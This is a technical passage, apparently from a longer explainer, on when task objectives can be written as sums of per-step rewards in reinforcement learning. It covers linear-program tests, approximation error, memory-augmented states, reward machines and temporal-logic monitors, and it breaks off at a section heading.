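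For each of the three demands, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no per-step reward can express. In their example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In the two-leg building, this corresponds to taking exactly one near route. By the swap test, the two acceptable paths have the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones under any per-step reward, so the acceptable paths cannot both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because each step occurs at the same time in both pairs.

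The combined cost of energy and disturbance has the same problem in reverse. Near-near and detour-detour should both rank above the mixed paths, but no additive reward can put both mixed paths last.

Some ordinary-sounding tasks can't be written as sums of per-step rewards either. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The right move in any given cell depends on which way the robot has been going. If the state contains only the robot's position, "always move in the same direction" can't be written this way for the same reason.

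The theorem shows that such tasks exist in some environments, not in all. Abel and Ho informally restate it as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. For example, in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Finding a reward, or proving that there is none

Abel and colleagues also show how to find a suitable reward whenever one exists. Their method uses a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints.

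For a ranking of paths, let $n(\tau)$ be the list of transition counts on path $\tau$ and $r$ the list of rewards, so that the total on $\tau$ is $r \cdot n(\tau)$. Suppose the designer wants path $b_i$ to beat path $w_i$, for $i = 1, \dots, k$. The linear program looks for rewards that make the smallest margin $\varepsilon$ as large as possible:

$$\text{maximise } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad r \cdot [\,n(b_i) - n(w_i)\,] \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

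Setting everything to 0 always satisfies the constraints. If a positive margin is possible, scaling up all the rewards increases it without limit, so in practice the designer also limits the size of the rewards. If the best margin is 0, no per-step reward produces the ranking.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its *dual*. Here, the dual asks for weights $y_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

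$$\sum_i y_i\,[\,n(b_i) - n(w_i)\,] = 0$$

Such weights rule out a reward. Multiplying the $i$-th constraint by $y_i$ and summing over all the constraints gives 0 on the left side and $\varepsilon$ on the right, so the margin cannot be positive. Conversely, by the duality theorem of linear programming, if no such weights exist, the margin has no upper limit and a suitable reward exists. A designer therefore always gets either a reward or weights that prove there is none.

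In the proof, the weights can be chosen as fractions because the counts are whole numbers, and multiplying by a common denominator makes the weights whole numbers too. This gives two collections of paths that contain every transition equally often, with each path in the first paired with one in the second that it should rank above. Any per-step reward gives both collections the same total, but to match the ranking it would have to give the first a higher total.

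For energy with a single penalty, the pairs are near-near preferred to near-detour, and detour-detour preferred to detour-near, which are the same four paths as in the swap test. Other proofs use more than four paths. In the earlier example with three pads and six possible paths, suppose the designer prefers touching the same pad twice. No swap is possible there, but preferring $xx$ to $xy$, $yy$ to $yz$ and $zz$ to $zx$ is enough to prove that no per-step reward fits these preferences.

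If the designer requires some paths to tie, the proof can use a tied pair in either direction, as long as at least one comparison is strict. For "ever disturbed", detour-detour should beat detour-near, and near-near should tie with near-detour. The first paths in these two comparisons together contain the same steps as the second paths, so no per-step reward produces this ranking. If ties aren't required, a penalty for each touch correctly ranks detour-detour first.

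These proofs can be short even in large models. If the differences between count lists span $D$ dimensions, $D + 1$ comparisons are enough. The building with twenty legs has over a million paths, but 21 comparisons are enough.

The method also works for policies if we replace the counts with the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours outside the set, which are policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into a best one without ever lowering the expected total. In their proof, they count at most one neighbour per action for each acceptable policy, which leaves out the number of states, but the corrected number is still manageable.

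The same argument gives a quick check by hand. If a set is expressible, one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. Near-detour and detour-near differ in two states, and both policies in between are unacceptable, so this set is not expressible.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric condition for the looser version. A reward and a cutoff can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no random mixture of acceptable policies has the same expected visits as a random mixture of unacceptable ones. In the task with exactly one near route, an even mixture of the two acceptable policies and an even mixture of the two unacceptable ones both take each route half the time, so no reward and cutoff can separate the two groups.

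Miura's remedy uses several rewards, each with a minimum expected total. To require exactly one near route, we could use one reward that counts near routes, with a minimum of 1, and another that counts them negatively, with a minimum of −1. This works for deterministic policies. But a robot that tosses a coin on each leg also averages one near route, so it meets both minimums even though half the time it takes two near routes or none. The remedy also requires an algorithm that handles constraints, and Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies under such constraints lose many of the convenient properties they have with an ordinary reward.

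The method has two practical limits. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward is NP-hard if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments but not by one reward in both, so a penalty that works in one building may fail in another. In their example, the same action keeps the agent in place in one environment and moves it in the other. If the reward depends only on the state, the acceptable policies require one state to be worth more in the first environment and less in the second.

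### How often random tasks are expressible

To see how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each point on their graphs and ran the linear program on each set. The environments had four states and three actions by default. The paper's appendix lists the other defaults as a discount of 0.95 and two policies per set.

In nearly all cases, some of the sets could not be expressed. More sets were expressible under the looser version of the demand than under the strict one. Expressibility also fell as the sets grew, and fell most noticeably as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

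These fractions don't estimate how often a designer's real goals would be inexpressible, because they depend on how the sets are drawn. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and each has 8 neighbours, which choose a different action in exactly one state. Two policies drawn at random have an 8 in 80 chance of being neighbours, so at least 90% of such pairs are inexpressible. A designer's acceptable policies will often resemble each other much more closely.

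Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that their method constructs. They used a small grid world with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, both had the agent move at right angles to the intended direction, so that it made progress by slipping. The agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 250 episodes of 10 steps, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

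With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both. Abel and colleagues point out that this doesn't make either reward better, because they express different objectives. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can learn from a constructed reward, but the designer had to specify the acceptable behaviour in full beforehand.

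*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) ranks policies higher if they reach good states sooner and more often and avoid bad states for longer, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. In any environment, its per-step rewards are guaranteed to lead to a policy that no other policy beats under this partial ranking.

### How much a stand-in can cost

When no per-step reward meets the demand, a designer can still use one as an approximation, and the swap test gives a lower limit on its error. If a swap changes the combined true total of the two paths, the approximation's errors on the four paths before and after the swap must account for that change, so at least one error is a quarter of it or more. For energy with a single penalty, the change is 24 − 19 = 5, so the error on some path is at least 1.25. Per-step penalties of 5.125 for a near route and 5.625 for a detour achieve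 this limit, with totals of 10.25, 10.75, 10.75 and 11.25.

If the stand-in is off by at most $\delta$ on every path, its expected total is off by at most $\delta$ for every policy. The policy that looks best under the stand-in is therefore at most $2\delta$ worse in true expected total than the best policy, even if the best policy uses memory. With $\delta = 1.25$, the loss is at most 2.5. Here it is 0, because near-near is best under both the stand-in and the true objective.

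The most obvious per-step penalty, the full 5 for each touch, gives totals of 14 for near-near, 12 for the mixed paths and 10 for detour-detour. The robot therefore takes both detours, for a total of 10, although the true total for near-near is only 9. A penalty of 2.5 per touch works better, giving 9, 9.5 and 10. Two of these totals are exact, and the robot makes the right choice even though the total for the mixed paths is too low.

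A penalty of the right size is not always enough when chance is involved. Suppose only the detour is open on the first leg, and a gust of wind disturbs the vase half the time before the robot reaches the doorway. The path passes through a "gust" or a "calm" state, so it records what happened, but the doorway state doesn't. The costs are:

| Choice on the second leg | After a gust | After calm | Expected cost |
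|---|---|---|---|
| near after a gust, detour after calm | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| always near | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| always detour | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

The first row requires memory. Without it, the best the robot can do is 12, whatever the reward, and tossing a coin at the doorway gives a result between 12 and 12.5. The size of the penalty determines which of the two memoryless choices the robot makes. The near route saves 3 joules, so the robot prefers it when the penalty per touch is below 3. Lowering the penalty from the full 5 to 2.5 therefore switches the robot from the detour to the near route, and reduces its loss relative to the policy that uses memory from 1.5 to 1.

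The figure of 2.5 is the average penalty for a touch on the second leg, because the penalty is 5 if the vase is still undisturbed and the probability of that is one half. But this probability depends on the wind and, in other cases, on what the robot did earlier, so a designer would have to adjust the 2.5 whenever either changes.

Now let the gust occur with probability $g$. The expected cost is $10 + 2g$ for the policy with memory, 12 for always going near, and $10 + 5g$ for always detouring. The loss from having no memory is the smaller of $2 - 2g$ and $3g$. It peaks at 1.2 when $g = 0.4$, where both histories are common, and is only 0.03 when $g = 0.01$. A per-step penalty is therefore good enough here if the vase is almost always disturbed, or almost always undisturbed, when the robot reaches the doorway.

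As runs get longer, exact values become harder to approximate. Take "ever disturbed" in a building with $n$ legs. We can assume that the best stand-in treats all legs alike, because averaging it over all orders of the legs doesn't increase its largest error. Its total is then $a + bk$ for $k$ touches. Making the errors at 0, 1 and $n$ touches equally large gives the smallest possible worst error:

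$$\delta = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

The best stand-in has an error of 0.25 for two legs and 0.475 for twenty. With twenty legs, it is hardly more accurate than guessing 0.5 for every path, which has an error of 0.5. A designer who needs to know whether a disturbance occurred should not rely on a stand-in, but a simple count can work well for keeping disturbances rare.

### Counting disturbances

Let $N$ be the number of touches in a run. If there are any touches, $N$ is at least 1, so the expected count can't be lower than the probability of a disturbance. If a run has at most $M$ touches, there is a limit in the other direction as well:

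$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; E[N] \;\le\; M \cdot P(N \ge 1)$$

A policy with an expected count of 0.01 therefore disturbs the vase on at most 1% of runs, even if one touch makes others more likely. The count is additive, so standard algorithms can minimise it without memory.

The expected count of touches is close to the probability of a disturbance when repeated touches are rare. With twenty legs and an independent 0.1% chance of a touch on each, the expected count is 0.02 and the probability is 0.0198. If the chance on each leg is 10%, the probability is 0.88 but the expected count is 2, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

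Minimising the count can also select the wrong policy. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of touching the vase ten times, and another has a 5% chance of touching it once. The expected counts are 0.1 and 0.05, so minimising the count selects the second policy, although it is five times as likely to disturb the vase.

When the true total is the energy a robot uses plus a one-time penalty for touching a vase, adding the penalty at every touch never underestimates it. So if the expected total with the per-touch penalty is within the limit, the true expected total is too. However, a robot that plans with the per-touch penalty will keep using 3 extra joules per leg to avoid the vase after touching it, even though further touches don't add to the true total.

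### Sums of high powers in place of a maximum

To penalize peak force, the designer can add up a high power of each reading, so that large readings dominate the sum. Suppose one landing has readings of 8 and 1 N, and another has two readings of 7 N. The second has the lower peak, but a plain sum gives it the larger penalty, 14 instead of 9.

| Power | Readings 8, 1 | Readings 7, 7 | Landing with the lower total |
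|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 8, 1 |
| 2 | 65 | 98 | 8, 1 |
| 5 | 32,769 | 33,614 | 8, 1 |
| 6 | 262,145 | 235,298 | 7, 7 |

Squared force, which several of the robot-walking papers use, still gives the wrong order here. The order is right from the sixth power onwards.

In general, let $c_t$ be the readings, none of them negative, and let $m$ be the largest of $n$ readings. Then

$$m^p \;\le\; \sum_t c_t^{\,p} \;\le\; n\,m^p$$

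A run with peak $a$ therefore always has a higher total than a run with a lower peak $b$ once $(a/b)^p$ exceeds $n$, which means $p > \log n / \log(a/b)$. The required power increases as the runs get longer or the peaks get closer. For peaks of 8 and 7 N, runs of two steps need the sixth power, but runs of 100 steps may need the 35th.

High powers produce enormous numbers, such as $8^{35} \approx 4 \times 10^{31}$, which worsen the instability that the capped impact penalty in *Olaf* was meant to prevent.

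When outcomes are random, rare large readings dominate the expected total. Suppose one policy always has a single reading of 7 N, while another has a single reading of 1 N on 99% of runs and 20 N on the other 1%. The expected peaks are 7 N and 1.19 N, but the expected sixth powers are 117,649 and about 640,000, so the sixth-power penalty strongly favours the first policy. This may suit a designer who wants to avoid hard impacts even when they are very unlikely, but it is wrong for one who wants the lowest expected peak.

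The power sum still gives an upper limit on the expected peak, since

$$E[m] \;\le\; \Big(E\Big[\sum_t c_t^{\,p}\Big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

For the second policy, this limit is about 9.3 N, nearly eight times the true value of 1.19 N.

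## The smallest memory that makes a property add up

A sum of high powers gives only an upper limit on the expected peak, and a count of touches gives only an upper limit on the probability of a disturbance. A designer who needs exact values has to add *memory*, which is information about the past stored in the state so that a per-step reward can use it. Many properties need very little memory.

### Turning the increment into a reward

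Any quantity in the increment that the current step does not determine has to come from the past. The designer can therefore build the reward in four steps:

1. Write out the increment and list the quantities in it that the state, action and next state do not determine. These quantities are the memory, $m$.
2. Write a rule that computes the new value of $m$ from its old value and the latest step. If the rule needs something else from the past, add that to $m$ too.
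3. Use the increment as the reward.
4. Work through a few paths by hand and check that the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score.

The state is now the pair $(s, m)$, and the reward depends on one step at a time.

For "ever disturbed", $m$ is a single bit that starts at 0. A step that touches the vase while the bit is 0 has a reward of 1 and sets the bit to 1. Every other step has a reward of 0 and leaves the bit unchanged. If a robot touches the vase on the second and fourth of five steps, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

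For "$x$ before $y$", the increment depends on whether the robot has touched $x$ and whether the pair is complete. These two facts have only three possible combinations, because the pair cannot be complete without a touch of $x$. The memory is therefore an automaton with three states:

| Memory | If the robot touches $x$ | If the robot touches $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| no $x$ yet | reward 0, go to "$x$ seen" | reward 0, stay |
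| $x$ seen | reward 0, stay | reward 1, go to "complete" |
| complete | reward 0, stay | reward 0, stay |

On the path $yxxyy$, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

For peak force, the memory $m$ is the highest reading so far, starting at 0. A reading $c$ has a reward of $\max(0, c - m)$, and the new memory is $\max(m, c)$. Readings of 3, 8 and 6 N have rewards of 3, 5 and 0, which add up to the peak of 8 N.

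The second step matters when the memory has to hold more than the increment depends on. Suppose a coffee delivery counts only if somebody asked for it exactly two steps earlier. Computing the increment requires one bit of memory, which records whether there was a request two steps ago. Updating that bit requires a second bit, which records whether there was a request one step ago.

### What a discount does to the increments

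With a discount of 0.9, the rewards 3, 5 and 0 add up to 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 instead of 8. Telescoping fails because the discount gives the two appearances of each intermediate value different weights. For a run of $T$ steps, with $f_t$ as the property's value after $t$ steps and $f_0 = 0$, the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (f_{t+1} - f_t) = \gamma^{T-1} f_T + (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} f_t$$

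In the example, this is 0.81 × 8 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 8) = 7.5, the expected peak for a robot that has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each of the first two steps.

The error can reverse the ranking of two landings. Readings of 8, 3 and 6 N have a discounted total of 8. Readings of 3, 6 and 8.2 N have a higher peak but a discounted total of 7.48, so an agent can lower its penalty by building up the force gradually.

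If runs end, the simplest remedy is to drop the discount. A designer who has to keep the discount can use a clock to cancel it, as for energy. Cancelling it changes the 5 to 5.56.

Another remedy, which needs no clock, is to use the reward $\gamma f_{t+1} - f_t$. The intermediate values cancel again, and the discounted total is $\gamma^T f_T - f_0$. For readings of 3, 8 and 6 N, the rewards are 2.7, 4.2 and −0.8, and their discounted total is 5.83, or 8 × 0.9³. When all runs have the same length, the factor $\gamma^T$ is the same for every run, so the ranking is correct and dividing by $\gamma^T$ recovers the peak. When lengths vary, the agent can reduce its penalty by prolonging the run. Over ten steps, the same peak of 8 N would count as 2.79.

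### The minimum number of memory values

The record that the increment suggests is sufficient but can be larger than necessary. For example, an average over exactly ten steps needs no memory, even though the increment of the running mean contains two quantities from the past. Finding the smallest record requires looking at the scores of finished runs.

Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories that end in the same state $s$, and let $q$ be any way to finish the run from there. As in the proof for the swap test, we assume that runs are finite and that the possible endings depend only on $s$. If there is a time limit, $s$ must therefore include a clock. The two histories are equivalent if there is one number $c$ such that

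$$F(hq) - F(h'q) = c \quad \text{for every ending } q$$

Two histories can share a memory value exactly when they are equivalent. The smallest possible number of memory values is the largest number of equivalence classes at any one state.

Only equivalent histories can share a memory value. Suppose that $h$ and $h'$ share one. The rewards and memory updates depend only on the state, the memory and the step, so any ending $q$ brings the same rewards after both histories. The two final scores can therefore differ only by the rewards from before $s$. Since this difference is the same for every $q$, $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent.

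One value per class is enough because the class itself can serve as the memory. The designer can update it using only the old class and the latest step. If $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent and both continue with the step $e$, then $he$ and $h'e$ are also equivalent, because putting $e$ in front of any ending of $he$ gives an ending of $h$.

The rewards must also depend only on the state, the class and the step. Choose a default ending $q^*_s$ for each state, as in the proof for the swap test, and score an unfinished history by $f(h) = F(hq^*_s)$. For a step $e$ from $s$ to $s'$, the increment is

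$$f(he) - f(h) = F(h\,e\,q^*_{s'}) - F(h\,q^*_s)$$

Replacing $h$ with $h'$ lowers both terms by the same $c$, so the increment doesn't change. The increments telescope to $F$ minus the score of the default run, a constant that the designer can add back as before. Different states can reuse the same memory values because the state already distinguishes their classes. The memory therefore needs only as many values as the largest class count at a single state, not the total over all states.

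In the two-leg building, the doorway has two histories and two endings:

| First leg | Energy if the robot ends near / detour | Ever disturbed, near / detour |
|---|---|---|
| near | 4 / 7 | 1 / 1 |
| detour | 7 / 10 | 1 / 0 |

For energy, the rows differ by 3 joules under both endings, so there is one class. For "ever disturbed", they differ by 0 under one ending and by 1 under the other, so there are two classes. Requiring equal differences is equivalent to the swap test. Without time stamps, a property is additive exactly when every state has a single class.

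Allowing a constant difference greatly reduces the memory needed. The robot may have used any number of joules by the time it reaches the doorway, but all these totals belong to one class because the rewards so far already account for them. Similarly, if no later force can exceed 6 N, histories with peaks of 7 N and 8 N can share a memory value because their final peaks always differ by 1 N.

### The connection to automata theory

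The theorem is a variant of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. A finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives an example in which the inputs $bab$ and $abb$ lead to different states, although no later input could make the results differ. Merging all such states gives the smallest automaton for the task. Two inputs belong to the same class if no later input could make their results differ, and a finite automaton exists exactly when the number of classes is finite.

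The classical theorem groups two paths only if they give the same result under every continuation, whereas summed rewards allow the results to differ by a constant. Research on weighted automata, which attach a number to each transition, uses the same looser condition. In *Pushing for weighted tree automata* (2017), two states are equivalent when their values differ by one fixed factor in every context, and this factor becomes a fixed difference if weights combine by addition. *Weighted Tree Automata* (2022) presents a theorem by Borchardt that links the existence of a deterministic weighted automaton to a finite number of such classes. *Myhill-Nerode Relation for Sequentiable Structures* (2017) covers machines that produce an output at each step, and also obtains the output between two classes as a difference that is the same for every continuation.

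These results depend on being able to undo a weight. *General semiring conditions for weighted L\* termination* (2026) describes a problem that can arise when weights are whole numbers multiplied along the path. If one history multiplies all later values by 2 and another by 3, neither history's values are whole-number multiples of the other's. A learning algorithm that only compares histories therefore keeps them separate, although a smaller automaton can treat both as multiples of 1. The algorithm finds a smallest automaton when every nonzero weight has an inverse. Real-valued rewards meet the corresponding condition for sums because one can always subtract them.

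A designer can shrink an oversized memory mechanically. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) describes a method that starts with a few large groups of states and splits them only where necessary. For rewards, the designer first computes the increments with default endings, so that equivalent memory values have identical rewards. At each environment state, the designer then groups the memory values that have the same reward for every step, and splits a group whenever the same step leads its members to different groups, until no more splits are needed.

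Suppose the designer of the twenty-leg building stores the number of touches, from 0 to 20. A near route gives a reward of 1 if the count is 0 and no reward otherwise, so the counts form two groups, 0 and 1 through 20. Another touch never moves a count from the second group back to the first, so no further split is needed and the 21 memory values reduce to two. For ordinary automata with $n$ states, Bassino and colleagues prove that the method's average running time grows no faster than $n \log n$, although the worst case is quadratic.

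### Minimal memory for decision processes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* for environments in which a hidden mode affects the rewards. The agent sees only part of the state, and each visible transition rearranges the hidden modes in a fixed way. Two modes belong to the same class if they give the same reward for every action and every possible step takes them to modes that also share a class. If the agent knows the class at the start, the smallest memory that tracks it exactly has as many values as the largest number of classes for any one observation. In one test environment, merging modes into classes reduced 216 combinations of observation and mode to 25.

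The result covers whether the number of touches is odd, because each touch swaps the modes "odd" and "even". It does not cover "ever disturbed", because a touch leads both "touched" and "untouched" to "touched", and a rearrangement never merges two modes.

*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) merges histories that no agent with a given amount of memory can tell apart, and proves that the resulting model of the environment is minimal and unique. However, its criterion concerns future observations rather than scores. In the two-leg building, the robot sees the same things after the doorway whichever route it took on the first leg, so the model needs only one doorway state, but an exact per-step reward for "ever disturbed" needs two. A model can therefore predict everything the robot will see without having enough memory to score the run.

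### How much memory common properties need

The table gives the number of memory values at the state that needs the most, assuming that all relevant events remain possible and that runs may end at any time.

| Property | What the memory records | Memory values |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, or time in steps | nothing | 1 |
| Ever disturbed | whether there was a touch | 2 |
| $k$ stages completed in a fixed order | number of stages completed | $k + 1$ |
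| $k$ stages completed in any order | which stages are complete | $2^k$ |
| Peak force, with $L$ possible levels | highest level so far | $L$ |
| Number of different cells visited, out of $n$ | which other cells the agent has visited | up to $2^{n-1}$ |
| Mean, varying length | sum and number of steps | grows with the run |
| Median, varying length | how often each reading occurred | grows with the run |

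A fixed order saves a lot of memory. Ten stages need 11 values if their order is fixed and 1,024 if they can be completed in any order. Each number falls by one if the run ends as soon as all the stages are complete.

The number of distinct cells visited can be written as a sum of rewards, with 1 for the starting cell and 1 each time the agent enters a new cell. Computing these rewards requires remembering which cells have been visited. With 20 cells, the agent has visited the current one and may have visited any combination of the other 19, which gives $2^{19}$ = 524,288 possibilities. If the agent can move directly between any two cells, each combination needs its own memory value. Suppose two paths end at the same cell, but only the first has visited cell $z$. Moving to $z$ next adds 1 to the second path's count and nothing to the first's, so the difference between their scores changes.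 That couldn't happen if the paths shared a memory value, because the move would then earn the same reward on both.

The layout can reduce this number. In a corridor of 20 cells, the visited cells always form an unbroken stretch, so the memory only has to record its two ends. For a robot that starts in the tenth cell and returns to it, there are 10 possible left ends and 11 possible right ends, so the memory needs 110 values.

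The size of a memory also depends on whether we count the numbers it stores or the values those numbers can take. A mean needs only two stored numbers, the sum and the step count, but these can take more and more values as the run gets longer. A median can need more stored numbers too. Extra low or high readings at the end can move any earlier reading into the middle, so with real-valued readings the memory must hold all of them. With ten possible levels, ten counters are enough, but after 20 steps they can have about ten million combinations. If the run is known to last exactly 21 steps, the memory never needs more than 11 readings, because the others can no longer become the median.

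The largest readings are easier to track than the median. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* lists the statistics that various objectives need, and for the $k$-th largest reading a list of $k$ numbers is enough. A designer who would accept the third-highest force instead of the median therefore needs to store only three numbers.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

A table like the one for "$x$ before $y$" is a small reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines such a machine by a finite set of states, a starting state, optional end states, and rules for moving between states and giving rewards. A separate labelling function detects events in the environment, such as "the agent has reached the coffee machine", and these events trigger the moves between states.

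In one example, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office while the machine is in the second state gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. Because both outcomes end the run, the machine needs only these two working states.

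A one-state reward machine can express any ordinary per-step reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also note that reward machines cannot distinguish histories by how many times the agent has reached a state. A designer can still score the number of visits, since a reward of 1 per visit adds up to that number with a one-state machine. The limit applies when the reward for a step depends on a count that can grow without bound. For example, a bonus for touching $x$ exactly as often as $y$ requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which has infinitely many possible values.

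Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use a Mealy machine, which attaches each reward to a transition. In their treasure hunt, finding a map, hiring a guide, reaching the treasure and selling it to the second jeweller bring rewards of 10, 25, 90 and 35, respectively. An agent that finds the map and sells it directly to the first jeweller receives 10 and then 60, but nothing for visiting the second jeweller afterwards. Rens and Raskin combine the machine with the environment and show that every strategy has the same expected value in the combined model as in the original problem.

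A Moore machine attaches rewards to states instead, and this can change the total. If "complete" has a reward of 1 in the automaton for "$x$ before $y$", the agent receives it again on every later step. To make the rewards add up to 1, the designer needs to put the reward on a fourth state, "just completed", that leads to "complete", which then has no reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build Moore machines from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They also build monitors that use numerical registers to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a run satisfies a formula. The register for "eventually" holds the highest value so far, and the register for "always" holds the lowest.

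These monitors reward the agent with the register's current value at each step, because frequent feedback helps training. The rewards then don't add up to the register's final value. If a condition holds to degrees of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 over three steps, the monitor for "eventually" gives rewards of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, which total 1.9, although the final value is 0.8. A designer who wants the total to equal the final value can keep the register and use its changes, 0.3, 0.5 and 0, as the rewards.

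The monitors treat safety rules similarly. Once the agent violates a rule, it receives a fixed reward, typically zero or negative, for the rest of the run. If that reward is negative, a violation on the second of ten steps brings nine penalties, while a violation on the last step brings one.

Temporal logic lets designers state a rule without drawing the automaton that tracks it. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses it for rules such as "close every door immediately after opening it" and "get permission before entering a restricted area". The method translates a formula into a deterministic automaton and then minimises it. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although Brafman and colleagues note that it is usually manageable. They say that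 Bacchus and colleagues' 1996 construction also tried to keep the added state small but did not produce the minimum.

Brafman and colleagues can also add a new formula to an existing minimal model and keep it minimal. Their automata track each formula separately, so a designer who only needs the total reward can sometimes use less memory. Suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 whenever the number of touches so far is even, and another gives 1 whenever it is odd. Tracking the two formulas takes two memory values, but the total reward is 1 on every step and needs no memory.

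### A general scheme with numerical memory

A finite machine can't store an arbitrary real number, so it can only approximate a peak measured on a continuous scale. The increment scheme that Nägele and colleagues described in 2024 avoids this by using a list of numbers, $h_t$, as the memory. With $c_t$ as the reading at step $t$, $\rho$ as the increment and $u$ as the update rule, the reward and the new memory are

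$$r_t = \rho(h_t, c_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = u(h_t, c_t)$$

They prove that, for every policy using this memory, the expected total in the new problem equals the expected score in the original one. The scheme always works if $h_t$ contains all past readings, but $h_t$ then grows with every step.

Nägele and colleagues therefore identify a large class of objectives for which a list of fixed length is enough. These objectives depend only on the number of steps and on $k$ running quantities, each updated one reading at a time by an operation such as a sum, product, maximum or minimum. The memory then needs at most $k + 1$ numbers.

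They also give a condition that they describe as necessary and sufficient for a list of fixed length. But it places no limits on the functions $\rho$ and $u$, and a single real number with unlimited digits can encode a list of any length, so the condition as stated excludes nothing. It becomes informative if the functions must be continuous or the numbers have limited precision. The class count does not depend on how the designer encodes the memory.

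One of their objectives is useful for search problems, where the agent changes a design step by step and only the best version counts. The memory holds the gap $h$ between the current cost and the lowest cost so far. If a step lowers the cost by $d$, the reward is $\max(0, d - h)$ and the new gap is $\max(0, h - d)$. Suppose the cost goes from 10 to 12 and then to 7. The first step has $d = -2$, so the reward is 0 and the gap becomes 2. The second has $d = 5$, so the reward is 3, which is the improvement from 10 to 7.

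Checking the telescoping before copying a formula can catch errors. The formula for the mean in Nägele and colleagues' table starts the count at 0, adds 1 for each reading, and divides by the count plus 1, so a single reading of 6 would score 3 instead of 6. Dividing by the count itself and setting the value before the first reading to 0 corrects this.

A small example in the paper shows why memory matters when chance is involved. The first reading is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The goal is to maximize the expected minimum of the two readings. The best policy gambles after a 1 and takes the certain 0 after a −1, and it averages −0.15. An earlier method without memory always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5. Memory accounts for only 0.05 of this 0.35 gap, since a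 policy that always gambles needs no memory and averages −0.2. The rest comes from the earlier method's incorrect recursion.

Nägele and colleagues also tested the scheme on larger tasks:

- In a simulated spacecraft landing, they penalised the maximum speed. This gave a consistently better trade-off between landing reward and maximum speed than penalising the sum of squared speeds.
- In a portfolio task with stock data from 2006 to 2021, training on the exact Sharpe ratio raised it from 10.51 to 13.33 on the training years, compared with a standard per-step approximation. On the test years the two methods were about equal, at 0.51 and 0.53, which Nägele and colleagues attribute to overfitting.
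- In simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent with the ordinary summed reward needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance as one rewarded for the best version so far.
- In designing quantum programs, the scheme made little difference in the search for new error-correcting codes, but it helped agents prepare the states that such codes use.

Learning was slow at first on search runs of many hundreds of steps. Nägele and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained agent mostly makes the design worse, so almost all of its rewards are zero.

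*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) changes the recursion but not the state or the rewards. Its value function predicts several statistics of the future rewards instead of one total. For a mean, for example, it predicts the number of remaining steps and the sum of their rewards. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats reward machines as a way to restore the recursion by enlarging the state, and distinguishes them from research into which other ways of combining rewards allow a recursion.

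On a portfolio task, *Recursive Reward Aggregation* reports a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.92 and 0.79, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper leaves a full study of random environments to future work. A new recursion cannot replace memory when the best action depends on the past. In the two-reading example, a policy that ignores the first reading cannot average more than −0.2, however the agent computes its values.

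## Training and running an agent with the added memory

Even with an exact reward, the agent may behave badly if it can't see the memory when it chooses an action, during training or afterwards, or if nothing detects the events that the memory records.

### The policy has to see the memory

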